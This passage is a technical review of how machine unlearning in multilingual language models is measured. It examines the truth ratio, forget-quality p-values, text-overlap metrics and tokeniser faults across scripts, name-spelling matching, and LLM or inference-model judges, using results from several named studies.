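The effect of NPO seems to spread much less, since unlearning in English left 84% of the access in the other languages. But it also left 18% in English, where gradient difference overshot the reference. So at least part of the contrast comes from how far unlearning had gone with each method when training stopped. Gradient difference also did more damage, lowering the probability of retained English answers from 0.98 to 0.74, while NPO lowered it only to 0.96. Some of the apparent removal by gradient difference may therefore be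 general harm to the model.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also found that unlearning spread somewhat better between languages with similar grammar, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammatical similarity accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Korean and English grammar are very different, yet unlearning in English removed about three quarters of the access in Korean.

### Truth ratio

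Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentences used in training, so Maini and colleagues also use a measure based on reworded answers. GPT-4 rewrote each correct answer, for example as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and wrote five false versions in the same style, such as one ending in "Romance". The truth ratio is the average answer probability of the false versions divided by the answer probability of the reworded correct one. If the false versions average 0.20 and the correct one gets 0.50, the ratio is 0.40. A low ratio means the model gives the correct answer more probability than the false ones, so successful unlearning should raise the ratio to the level of the reference.

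In the ten-language experiment, the truth ratio and the answer probability often disagreed about how much had been removed. The English ratio was 0.48 before unlearning and 0.67 in the retain-only model, which serves as the reference. Gradient difference in English reduced the probability of the original answers to zero but raised the ratio only to 0.51, about a sixth of the way to the reference. The model had probably lost the taught sentences but kept much of its preference for the correct facts. In Korean, the ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.66, which is close to full removal given a reference of 0.67. In Japanese, it fell from 0.62 to 0.56, away from the reference of 0.74. These are averages over only 40 questions, and dividing one tiny probability by another gives erratic results. Even so, a tester who relied on residual access alone would have recorded complete removal in all three languages.

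Token counts affect this measure too. If a correct answer is 16 times as likely as a false one, the ratio is 0.06 when both are one token long and 0.50 when both are four tokens long. This may be why the Hindi ratios are so close, at 0.73 for the fine-tuned model and 0.81 for the reference.

### Forget quality and its p-value

Maini and colleagues use the truth ratio to measure forget quality. They calculate the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the share of questions at or below each value of the ratio for the two models. It converts the largest difference between these shares into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 shows that the models differ, and Maini and colleagues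 treat a high p-value as a sign of good forgetting.

But a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference, not that the models are alike. With few questions, the test can miss a large difference. The table gives the largest gap that still produces a p-value above 0.05 for each TOFU forget set, calculated from the test's formula. The last column gives p-values for a fine-tuned Llama 3 before any unlearning, from *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026).

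| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes at 0.05 | p-value before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.135 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 20 | 400 | 0.095 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

The fine-tuned model had learned the facts in all three cases, and the gaps behind its p-values are similar, roughly 0.35 to 0.43. The p-value falls mostly because there are more questions. A model could keep more than half of that gap and still pass with 40 questions, but it would have to close about three quarters of it to pass with 400.

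This complicates Lizzo and Heck's finding that larger forget sets are harder to unlearn. NPO scored 0.79 with 40 questions, 0.63 with 200 and 0.03 with the largest set, but some of that decline would have happened even if NPO had worked equally well each time. Testers could avoid the problem by reporting the gap with a margin of error and deciding beforehand how large a gap they would accept.

A low p-value is also easy to misread, because it doesn't give the direction of the difference. Gradient ascent in English left Lizzo and Heck's Llama 3 useless (its utility score was zero), with a p-value of about 10⁻²². It failed the test because its behaviour was nothing like the reference model's, which is little evidence of whether the facts survived.

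### Seven versions of TOFU

Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added romanised versions of the last two. They made a model unlearn 20 authors in one version and tested it in the others. Most of their results use their own method, UNLEARN, which finds the directions in a model's weights that encode the forget set, excludes what they share with related tasks, and subtracts the rest.

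Lizzo and Heck count a p-value above 0.1 as success and attribute this threshold to TOFU, although Maini and colleagues use 0.05 there. The higher threshold is stricter, and it changes which methods pass. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned and tested in English, only UNLEARN passed on all three of their main models. At 0.05, a rival method called FLAT would also have passed on all three, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.08. When they unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, however, FLAT failed by a wide margin, while UNLEARN passed.

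The table shows the results for Llama 3 after UNLEARN in English. The gaps are calculated from the p-values, assuming the test used all 400 questions.

| Tested in | p-value | Verdict at 0.1 | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | pass | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | pass | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Italian | 0.249 | pass | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | fail | 0.30 | 0.10 |
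| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | pass | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Lizzo and Heck conclude that script affects how far unlearning spreads. They may be right, but the two forms of Hindi differ by only 0.02 in these figures, and labelling one a pass and the other a fail makes the difference look much larger. The evidence that direction matters is stronger. Unlearning in Hindi left a p-value of 0.002 in English and less than one in a million in Italian.

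Some results are so close to the 0.05 threshold that a single question can decide whether the model passes. Aya 23, another multilingual model, scored 0.0457 in Chinese after unlearning in English, which fails, and 0.0517 in romanised Hindi after unlearning in Italian, which passes. With 400 questions, a gap of 39 questions gives a p-value of 0.045 and a gap of 38 gives 0.054. Magistral, a newer model, had similarly close results, with 0.0493 in Italian after unlearning in Spanish and 0.0521 in Spanish after unlearning in romanised Chinese. Its passes are also less impressive than they look, because it already scored about 0.01 in English, Spanish and Italian before any unlearning. The test showed only a small difference between its fine-tuned and retain-only versions, so there was little to remove.

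Unlearning jointly in every version except the one tested usually worked better than unlearning in just one other language. In Hindi, Aya 23 scored 0.201 after joint unlearning and 0.040 after unlearning in English alone. Lizzo and Heck report that the joint approach always did better, but in their own Spanish results, Aya 23 scored 0.165 after joint unlearning and 0.248 after unlearning in English alone.

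The study has inconsistencies too. It describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model, so a high p-value would mean unlearning had changed nothing. But the very low scores before unlearning make sense only if the comparison was with a retain-only model. The study also gives two values for UNLEARN on Mixtral in English, 0.334 and 0.215.

Lizzo and Heck's later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describes the test correctly and uses 0.215 throughout. Its results for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 come from the January experiment, so they don't confirm it independently.

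## Matching written answers across languages, scripts and spellings

Chatbot users see written answers rather than probabilities, so testers also let the model reply freely and compare each reply with a stored reference answer. With thousands of replies in many languages, they usually use a program that measures how much the two texts overlap. These text-overlap metrics compare spelling rather than meaning, so a correct answer in another language or script can score zero.

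### Three text-overlap metrics

Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

ROUGE-L, a metric from research on summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has *L* words, the reference *r* words and the reply *a* words, then:

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*r* + *a*)

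chrF++, a metric from research on translation, compares sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words. For each length, it calculates the share of the reply's sequences that occur in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the reply (recall). It averages each over the eight lengths, then combines the two averages, treating recall as twice as important.

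Susan Ashley is one of the people invented for *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and one stored answer about her is "This person was born in Mexico". The table shows how five replies score against that sentence, with full stops omitted. The Hindi and Spanish replies use the study's own translations.

| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
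| Susan Ashley was born in Mexico | 0 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| इस व्यक्ति का जन्मस्थान मेक्सिको है (Hindi) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is vyakti ka janmasthan Mexico hai (romanised Hindi) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Esta persona nació en México (Spanish) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| This person was born in Canada (wrong) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The wrong reply gets the highest ROUGE-L and chrF++ scores because it repeats everything in the reference answer except the fact. The romanised Hindi reply scores above zero in ROUGE-L only because it uses the English spelling of "Mexico".

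Testers normally compare a Hindi reply with a translated reference answer, and the Hindi reply in the table would match it exactly. But a model can also say "Susan Ashley का जन्म मेक्सिको में हुआ था", which means the same but shares only two words with the stored sentence. This reply's ROUGE-L score is 0.29, compared with 0.67 for the reworded English.

Grammar can cause a mismatch even without rewording. Russian place names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence. The study inserted dictionary forms into its Russian sentences, which produced *rodilsya v Meksika* for "was born in Mexico" instead of the correct *rodilsya v Meksike*. A model that answered in correct Russian would fail exact match.

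### A model that answered in Chinese

Hwang and colleagues invented 40 people with seven details each, such as a birthday, a job and a religion. They wrote the questions and answers in English and had GPT-4o translate the sentences and details into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Qwen2, a multilingual model from Alibaba, and Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English, on all 1,400 question-answer pairs until both reproduced the answers almost perfectly. Then they applied gradient ascent or gradient difference to the English version of the forget set and tested the models in all five languages.

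The table shows results for Qwen2 after unlearning with gradient difference. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply contained the stored information in any language. N-Mix, in the last column, measures language confusion on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question language | Forget set, exact match | Forget set, judge | Retain set, exact match | Retain set, judge | N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 |
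| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 96 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 100 |

Exact match and ROUGE-L can miss a correct answer when it is in a different language from the question. After unlearning, both metrics scored the forget set at zero in four of the five languages, which would normally mean that the model had lost all of that knowledge. But the retain set also scored zero or close to it in those languages, so either unlearning had badly damaged the model or the metrics had failed. The replies showed that the metrics had failed, because Qwen2 was answering almost every question in Chinese. For example, when asked in German about Melanie Ball's education, it correctly replied in Chinese that this person had graduated from high school.

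The judge marked half of the forget-set answers and 92% of the retain-set answers as correct. The forget-set figure is rough because the scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests only 14 questions per language, probably about two people. Some of the correct answers may also be guesses, since gender, for example, has only two possible values in this data.

Llama 2 served as a comparison because it answered in the language of the question. On its forget set, exact match was 0.36 in English and between 0.57 and 0.64 in the other languages, and its retain scores were at least 0.87. The judge's totals for the forget set differed from exact match by at most one question in any language, so the knowledge the judge found in Qwen2 was probably real.

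To measure language confusion, Hwang and colleagues cut each reply into overlapping fragments of *n* words and let a program called Lingua identify the language of each:

N-Mix*ₙ* = 100 × (fragments not in the question's language) / (all fragments)

The final score is the average for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. It excludes single words and pairs because Lingua is unreliable on such short fragments. Qwen2 averaged 79 over the five languages and Llama 2 averaged 0.27.

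Their explanation is that unlearning in English lowers the probability of the English words in an answer, and a multilingual model can do this by switching to words with the same meaning in another language. Llama 2 has weaker links between languages, so it shifts the probability to other English words. To test this, they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It answered English questions in Spanish, with an N-Mix of 99, while German scored 9 and the other three languages scored less than 1.

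Two further results support this account. Confusion nearly disappeared when they unlearned the facts in all five languages, which left the model no language to switch to. It also didn't appear when they had taught the facts only in English, so the model had never learned the answers as Chinese sentences.

The explanation fits Llama 3.1 better than Qwen2. Making English answers less likely doesn't obviously explain why a model would stop answering German or Russian questions in those languages. Unlearning may instead have disturbed a more general mechanism that chooses the language of a reply. The researchers also argue that each model switched to the language it represents most like English, but the evidence for Llama 3.1 is weak. Spanish and German had nearly the same similarity to English (0.94 and 0.93), and it was measured only in the model's first layer.

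Weaker unlearning didn't solve the problem. When forgetting had a fifth of the weight, N-Mix stayed at 100 for English questions and fell substantially only for Korean, to 66. A simpler remedy would be to compare each reply with the stored answer in all five languages and keep the highest score. The published Chinese replies follow the sentences the model learned, so exact match would probably have caught most disclosures without a judge.

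### One foreign word

A model can also switch language for only the key word. *μ²-Bench* contains an English answer that the model completed with "wolves" before unlearning. After unlearning, its most likely next word was "lobos", the Spanish for wolves. ROUGE-L can't match the two words, as Hwang and colleagues point out, so "lobos" gets the same score as any wrong animal. Spanish wasn't one of the training languages, so a model can switch to a language in which it never learned the answer.

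N-Mix would be very low for such a reply. Suppose the answer has six words and only the last is Spanish. It contains four three-word fragments, and Lingua might label only the final one as Spanish and all the longer fragments as English. The scores for fragments of three, four, five and six words would then be 25, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of about 6. A low N-Mix therefore doesn't show that text-overlap scores are safe to use.

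### Software that deletes the answer

To compute ROUGE-L, a program first splits the text into words with a tokeniser, which is separate from the model's own. A poor choice of tokeniser can ruin the score. Google's widely used rouge-score package by default converts text to lower case and replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with spaces. This removes Hindi, Russian and Japanese words entirely and splits "México" into "m" and "xico".

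The PyPI page for *紅 (kurenai)*, a replacement package, illustrates the fault with the Japanese words for dog and cat. The original package gives them a score of 0 when it compares them with themselves. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) reports a similar "Zero-ROUGE" problem with Bengali stories.

The fault also affects other tools that rely on Google's package. The version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, passes text to the package without a tokeniser unless the user supplies one. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that this can produce scores of zero or nearly zero in other scripts.

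The default can also give a wrong answer a perfect score. The Hindi sentences "Susan Ashley का जन्म मेक्सिको में हुआ था" and "Susan Ashley का जन्म कनाडा में हुआ था" say she was born in Mexico and Canada, respectively. Removing the Hindi words leaves only "susan ashley" in both, so ROUGE-L is 1.00. Test sets that keep names in Latin letters can therefore produce scores that are too high or too low.

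The default tokeniser also preserves dates. When asked in Korean for Melanie Ball's date of birth (1955-02-22), Llama 2 answered 1955-02-02 after unlearning. The tokeniser would reduce the reference answer and the reply to their numbers, giving a score of 0.67. This score happens to be fair, since the reply disclosed the correct year and month, whereas exact match would count it as a complete failure.

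The zeros for Qwen2 had a different cause. The same study reports high ROUGE-L scores for Llama 2 in Russian, Korean and Chinese, so its software must have kept the characters in those scripts.

### Languages without spaces between words

Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole sentence as one word. ROUGE-L then gives no partial credit, and a reply that gets only the fact wrong scores 0 instead of the 0.83 it might get in English. Hwang and colleagues' results show this effect. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

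| Language | Model | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Average ROUGE-L of replies that failed exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Russian | Llama 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Thai | Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Chinese | Llama 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The Thai answers have a space before the fact and no other spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces counts two words, and a reply with the wrong fact gets exactly half the full score. Chinese replies scored either full marks or zero. By ROUGE-L, Llama 2 retained much more of the forget set in English than in Chinese. By exact match, it retained more in Chinese, as one would expect after unlearning in English.

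Splitting Chinese into single characters creates the reverse problem. The stored answer "这个人毕业于高中" means "this person graduated from high school". Changing one of its eight characters gives "这个人毕业于初中", which means "this person graduated from middle school". The wrong answer scores 0.88 when compared by character. *MTG* (2021), a set of tests for multilingual text generation, reports that Chinese gets relatively high scores on BLEU, another overlap metric, for this reason.

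Researchers have split text in several other ways. *XL-HeadTags* (2024) uses the word pieces of a multilingual language model, which cover 104 languages. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) uses different tools for different languages, including one specifically for Korean.

No single way of splitting text into words works best in every language. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of how complete summaries were. In languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, a better tokeniser raised the correlation from −0.23 to 0.08, which is still close to zero. In languages that build long words from many parts, it made agreement worse than splitting at spaces. These results concern summaries, and short factual answers may behave differently, but they give little reason to compare ROUGE-L scores across languages. Gonella, Menini and Guerini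 (2026) compare scores only within each language in *CrisiLangs*, a collection of emergency warnings in five languages.

### Characters, digits and calendars

Two words can look identical on screen but be stored as different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows the é in "México" to be either one character or an e followed by a separate accent. Exact match treats these two versions as different unless the program first converts both texts to the same form, which is called normalisation. Normalisation doesn't merge every pair of lookalikes. For example, Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different characters for the letters *k* and *y*, so a correct Persian answer typed on an Arabic keyboard can still be marked wrong.

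Too much cleaning creates false matches. Many programs ignore accents by separating them from their letters and deleting them, which turns "México" into "Mexico". But Unicode puts several Hindi vowel signs in the same category as accents, so the same step makes मेला (*melā*, a fair) and मैला (*mailā*, dirty) identical.

Digits and calendar years also need converting. Hindi can write 1955 as १९५५, and standard normalisation does not convert those digits. The year may also differ by calendar: 1955 is 2498 in the Thai calendar, and 22 February 1955 fell in the year 1333 of the Iranian one. Hwang and colleagues stored birthdays as year, month and day in the same digits for every language. This works as long as the model repeats the format it learned, but a model that has learned a date only in English might output it in Thai form when prompted in Thai.

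### A test that found no leakage in Hindi

These faults make a score of zero hard to interpret, as one test shows. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught the TOFU facts to a small Llama 3.2 model, then made it unlearn those about two authors, separately using NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, the last of which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. They translated the 40 questions about those authors into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3.

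Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or about 3%, passed that threshold. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, and 2.5% in Chinese. It was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese for all four methods. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the low rates, because 279 of the 280 questions passed a back-translation check, with an average similarity of 0.89.

The paper doesn't name the tokeniser or give the language of the reference answers, and either could explain the zeros:

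- If the references were in English, a correct reply in Hindi would share no words with them, whatever the tokeniser.
- If the references were in Hindi and the program used the default in Google's package, it would have deleted nearly all of both texts.
- If the references were in Hindi and the tokeniser kept the script, the zeros would mean that the model hadn't reproduced the stored wording.

Even in the third case, the zeros wouldn't show that unlearning had removed anything, because the study reports no scores in these languages from before unlearning.

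The German figure could be too high, because a wrong reply can count as a leak if it repeats the name in the stored answer. One stored answer is "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male." The German reply "Der Autor Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti ist weiblich" says the author is female. The default tokeniser splits the name into four words, which both sentences share, so the reply scores 0.53 and counts as a leak. It would score higher against a German reference. A correct Hindi reply with the name in Hindi script would score 0 under the same tokeniser. All four methods had the same rate in German, which suggests that the same four questions may have passed the threshold each time, perhaps because of shared names. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the threshold against human judgements.

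Testers can detect the worst of these problems by scoring each reference answer against itself. Any score below 1 indicates a fault in the software. They can then score deliberately wrong answers, such as "Canada" for "Mexico", to see how high a wrong answer can score in each language.

### Spelling variants of names

A scoring program can avoid giving credit for repeated wording by looking only for the fact, but this introduces other errors. A search for "male" will also match "female", and a search for an author's name will accept a reply that denies the author wrote the book.

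If the fact is a name, the program also has to recognise different spellings. Suppose a tester asks who wrote the novel *Kazakhstan Echoes*, and the correct answer is the TOFU author Nikolai Abilov. A Hindi reply might spell the name निकोलाई अबिलोव or निकोलाय अबीलोव, and both are reasonable.

The simplest solution is an alias list, which stores several accepted spellings for each answer. Question-answering tests often take these lists from Wikipedia or Wikidata, but those sources don't cover invented people, so the tester has to write the list. Correct answers are rejected if their spelling isn't on the list. Adding shorter forms catches more correct answers but can also let wrong ones pass. If the list includes "Abilov", for example, a reply that wrongly names Nikita Abilov would pass.

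Another approach is to transliterate both names into Latin letters and compare the results. Transliteration systems can spell the same name in different ways, so programs often allow for small mismatches. Edit distance counts the letters that one must add, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Soundex, a 1918 code for filing names by sound, keeps the first letter and turns the next consonants into numbers, using the same number for similar consonants.

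The table applies both methods to six replies. "Nikolai Abilov" has the Soundex codes N240 and A141.

| Reply | Correct? | In Latin letters, without accents | Edit distance | Soundex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Николай Абилов | yes | nikolay abilov | 1 | N240 A141 |
| निकोलाई अबिलोव | yes | nikolai abilova | 1 | N240 A141 |
| निकोलाय अबीलोव | yes | nikolaya abilova | 3 | N240 A141 |
| Nikolai Akilov | no | nikolai akilov | 1 | N240 A241 |
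| Nikita Abilov | no | nikita abilov | 3 | N230 A141 |
| Nicole Appleby | no | nicole appleby | 8 | N240 A141 |

No edit-distance limit separates the correct names from the wrong ones. A limit of 1 rejects the second Hindi spelling but accepts Akilov, and a limit of 3 accepts both Hindi spellings but also Akilov and Nikita. Soundex handles those five names correctly, but it can't distinguish Nikolai Abilov from Nicole Appleby. Its results also depend on the transliteration. If a system wrote the Russian first name as "Nikolaj", Soundex would code it as N242 and reject a correct answer.

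Transliteration can also erase the difference between two names. Hindi script implies a short *a* after a consonant. Speakers drop it at the end of a word, but a strict transliteration keeps it, so the man's surname अबिलोव (Abilov) becomes "abilova". The woman's form, अबिलोवा, becomes "abilovā", which is identical once the program removes accents. Ignoring a final *a* doesn't help, because it also merges the man's and woman's names in Russian. The Russian word "Абилова" is also ambiguous, since it can be a woman's surname or mean "of Abilov".

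The effect of these false matches depends on which names the model is likely to produce. If the dataset contains no one called Akilov or Appleby, a loose rule may do little harm, but in a dataset with several members of the same family it could mark wrong answers as correct. Testers can measure this risk by running the rule on every pair of different names in the dataset and counting the matches. They can estimate how many correct answers the rule misses by asking the fine-tuned model about the retain set, where it should produce the right names, and having someone read the rejected replies.

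## Judging written answers by meaning

A program that compares spelling rejects the Spanish "lobos" when the reference answer is "wolves", yet gives a high score to a sentence that matches the reference wording but states the wrong fact. Many testers therefore use a second language model to judge whether a reply states the same fact as the reference answer, whatever its wording or language. This model also makes mistakes, probably more often in languages it processes poorly.

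### Comparing the two answers directly

For *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the reference answer and the tested model's reply and ask for a yes or no. They instruct it to consider only the value, such as the colour or the job, and to ignore the language of the reply. It should accept synonyms, other scripts and extra commentary around a correct answer, but reject refusals, hedged answers, and close but different values, such as "navy" for "blue".

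The judge needs to know several languages to grade some of the replies Gemma 3 gave after unlearning with NPO. One of the invented people, Terrance Costa, has a mother who is a teacher. When asked about her job in English, the model once gave the Spanish word for a teacher (*profesora*) and once the Portuguese word for a gardener (*jardineira*), so the judge needs some Spanish and Portuguese to accept the first reply and reject the second. When asked in Latvian about Costa's favourite childhood toy, the model replied "Kites". This is correct, but the Latvian word in the reference, *pūķis*, also means "dragon", so a judge with weak Latvian might reject the reply.

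The judge doesn't see the question, so it could accept some wrong answers. Each profile includes the jobs of the person, the father and the mother. If the question asks for the mother's job, which is "teacher", and the model answers that the father is a teacher, the judge may accept the answer because the job matches.

The rule about close values is also hard to apply across languages. Thai has separate everyday words for dark and light blue. If the reference answer uses one and the reply uses the other, a strict judge will count the fact as forgotten, although an English speaker would call both colours blue.

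### Translating both answers into English first

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues translate the reply and the reference into English with NLLB-200, then use GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the two translations mean the same thing. They translate first because judging directly in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) can be ambiguous. However, translation errors can cause scoring errors.

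The translator may repair a bad reply, turning garbled Tamil into a clear statement of the correct fact. It may also merge different answers. The dataset treats "metro or subway" and "commuter rail" as separate ways of getting to work, but if both are translated as "train", the judge will accept one for the other.

The translator might correct a misspelt name that the model had only partly retained, or it might drop or change a correct one. This matters little if the fact being tested is a person's degree, but it could decide the result if the fact is the name itself, as in TOFU's questions about who wrote a book.

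Translation also favours replies that repeat the taught wording. If the reply is identical to the reference, NLLB should translate both the same way, so they will match even if the translation is wrong. NLLB may make a different error when it translates a reworded reply. The method can therefore miss knowledge when the reply is reworded, especially in languages that NLLB translates badly.

Language confusion is another problem, because NLLB must be given the source language. If a program labels every reply to a Tamil question as Tamil, NLLB may return nonsense when the reply is in English.

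### Testing whether each answer implies the other

Xiang and colleagues used a smaller model trained for natural language inference. Given two statements, it gives the probabilities that the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The model is a version of XLM-RoBERTa and works in many languages.

Two statements have the same meaning if each entails the other, so the researchers test both directions. If *x* is the reply and *y* is the reference answer, the score is:

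S = [E(*x*, *y*) + E(*y*, *x*)] / 2 × [1 − C(*x*, *y*)] × [1 − N(*x*, *y*)]

E, C and N are the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The last two brackets move the score towards zero when the reply contradicts the reference or, like a refusal, is unrelated to it.

The table applies the formula to the reference "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction", using made-up probabilities.

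| Reply | E(*x*, *y*) | E(*y*, *x*) | C(*x*, *y*) | N(*x*, *y*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her genre is given correctly in other words | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| The same, but the inference model is less certain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| She writes historical fiction set in Spain | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| She writes fiction | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
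| She writes romance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Adding a detail to a correct reply halves its score, even though the reply still discloses the whole fact. Uncertainty in the inference model also lowers the score, because it reduces the entailment average and raises the penalties. If the inference model is less certain in Russian than in Chinese, correct Russian replies will score lower, and the unlearned model will seem to have forgotten more in Russian.

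Short correct replies can also be scored too low, because the inference model isn't given the question. One TOFU question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the taught answer repeats the place and date. The reply "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is correct, but a name alone doesn't entail that the person was born there on that day.

Xiang and colleagues checked the scores by having people judge 50 answers per language. The evaluators were native speakers, except the English evaluator, who was fluent. For three of the languages, the researchers also tested a GPT-5 judge and ROUGE-L. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human evaluator.

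| Language | Inference model | GPT-5 judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.3% | 94% | 62% |
| Turkish | 91.7% | not tested | not tested |
| English | 88.3% | 96% | 66% |
| German | 86.7% | 94% | 68% |
| Russian | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |

Both meaning-based methods clearly beat ROUGE-L. GPT-5 also did better than the inference model in English and German, but the samples are small. With 50 answers, an observed agreement of 94% is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 98%.

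These results may not carry over to other languages, because the five tested are all among the 15 in XNLI, the collection of inference examples used to train the model. XNLI does not include Hausa or Tamil, for example.

### Checking a judge fact by fact

A high agreement rate can mislead when most replies fall into one category. If 90% of replies disclose nothing after unlearning, a judge that always says "no disclosure" will agree with a human 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

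κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless judge gets a kappa of 0, and a judge that always agrees with the human gets 1.

Skow and colleagues report kappa for their judge, Qwen3.5-27B. They split each reference answer into single facts, and the judge grades a reply's disclosure of each fact as none, partial or full. For example, a reply might fully disclose a birthplace but only partly disclose a date of birth by giving just the year. A reply counts as full leakage if it fully discloses every fact, and as "any disclosure" if it at least partly discloses one. The judge also sees the question. It flags gibberish and replies in the wrong language separately from disclosure, so a disclosure in the wrong language still counts.

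As a test of the judge, GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Qwen's grades were then compared with a human rater's on 192 facts, using 60 answers on which the two models agreed and 60 on which they differed.

| What was graded | Agreement with the human | Kappa (95% interval) | Judge's rate minus human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact as none, partial or full | 81.8% | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.77) | n/a |
| Full leakage | 94.7% | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.98) | −4.1 points |
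| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.87) | −11.4 points |

The judge recognised full leakage well but underestimated the share of answers with any disclosure by 11.4 percentage points. It also disagreed with the human on 11.4% of answers, so nearly every disagreement was a disclosure the judge missed.

Partial disclosures are common enough for this to matter. In one set of comparison runs with the Aya model, the judge found full leakage in 29% of replies and any disclosure in 52%, so more than four in ten of those disclosures were partial. The researchers' method for choosing which languages to unlearn in lowered the rate of any disclosure to 47%. That five-point improvement is less than half the judge's undercount. It is still meaningful if the judge misses disclosures equally often in both sets of replies, but the check can't show whether the judge does.

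The sample was probably harder than usual, because the two models disagreed on half of its answers but on only 8.8% of the full set. Agreement on typical answers may therefore be higher. The answers also came from a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is smaller than the models in the main experiments and may make different mistakes.

Skow and colleagues don't say which languages the human check covered. They used the judge on replies in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and few people can read all six. If the rater saw mostly English replies, the kappa of 0.64 is little evidence of how well the judge grades replies in Arabic.

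### Languages that the judge reads badly

There is little evidence from low-resource languages, and the most relevant comes from a different task. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether models would write misinformation on request, and used Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o to judge whether each reply complied or refused. The judges typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. Agreement was consistently high in English, Arabic, French and Turkish, but notably lower and more variable in Igbo, a low-resource language spoken mostly in Nigeria.

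Recognising a refusal is probably easier than checking a fact. A refusal often has a stock opening and is much shorter than the text the user asked for, so a judge may recognise one without understanding every word. To check whether an answer gives a person's correct job, the judge has to understand the word for that job. Judges' accuracy in unlearning tests could therefore fall in languages where they still recognise refusals well.

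A judge may reject a correct Igbo reply that it can't interpret, which makes the fact look forgotten. It may also accept a wrong reply. In *μ²-Bench*, a wrong reply often shares the name and nearly all the wording with the reference, so a judge that can't interpret the last word may rely on the rest, which matches.

Using two judges can reveal some of these problems, since the replies they disagree on deserve a closer look. But they can also agree and both be wrong, because they may share the same misunderstandings.

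### When probability and written answers disagree

Even a perfect judge can give a different result from the answer probability. *μ²-Bench* reports both, and the table shows three results for the smallest forget set, measured in the training languages. That set covers 20 facts about each of two people in four languages, or 160 answers in total.

| Model and training languages | Unlearning method | Answer probability, before and after | Judged correct, before and after |
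|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans) | LingTea | 99.99% → 45.32% | 100% → 91.88% |
| Gemma 3 12B (same languages) | Gradient ascent | 99.99% → 72.44% | 100% → 91.88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai) | Gradient ascent | 99.70% → 50.55% | 99.38% → 15.62% |

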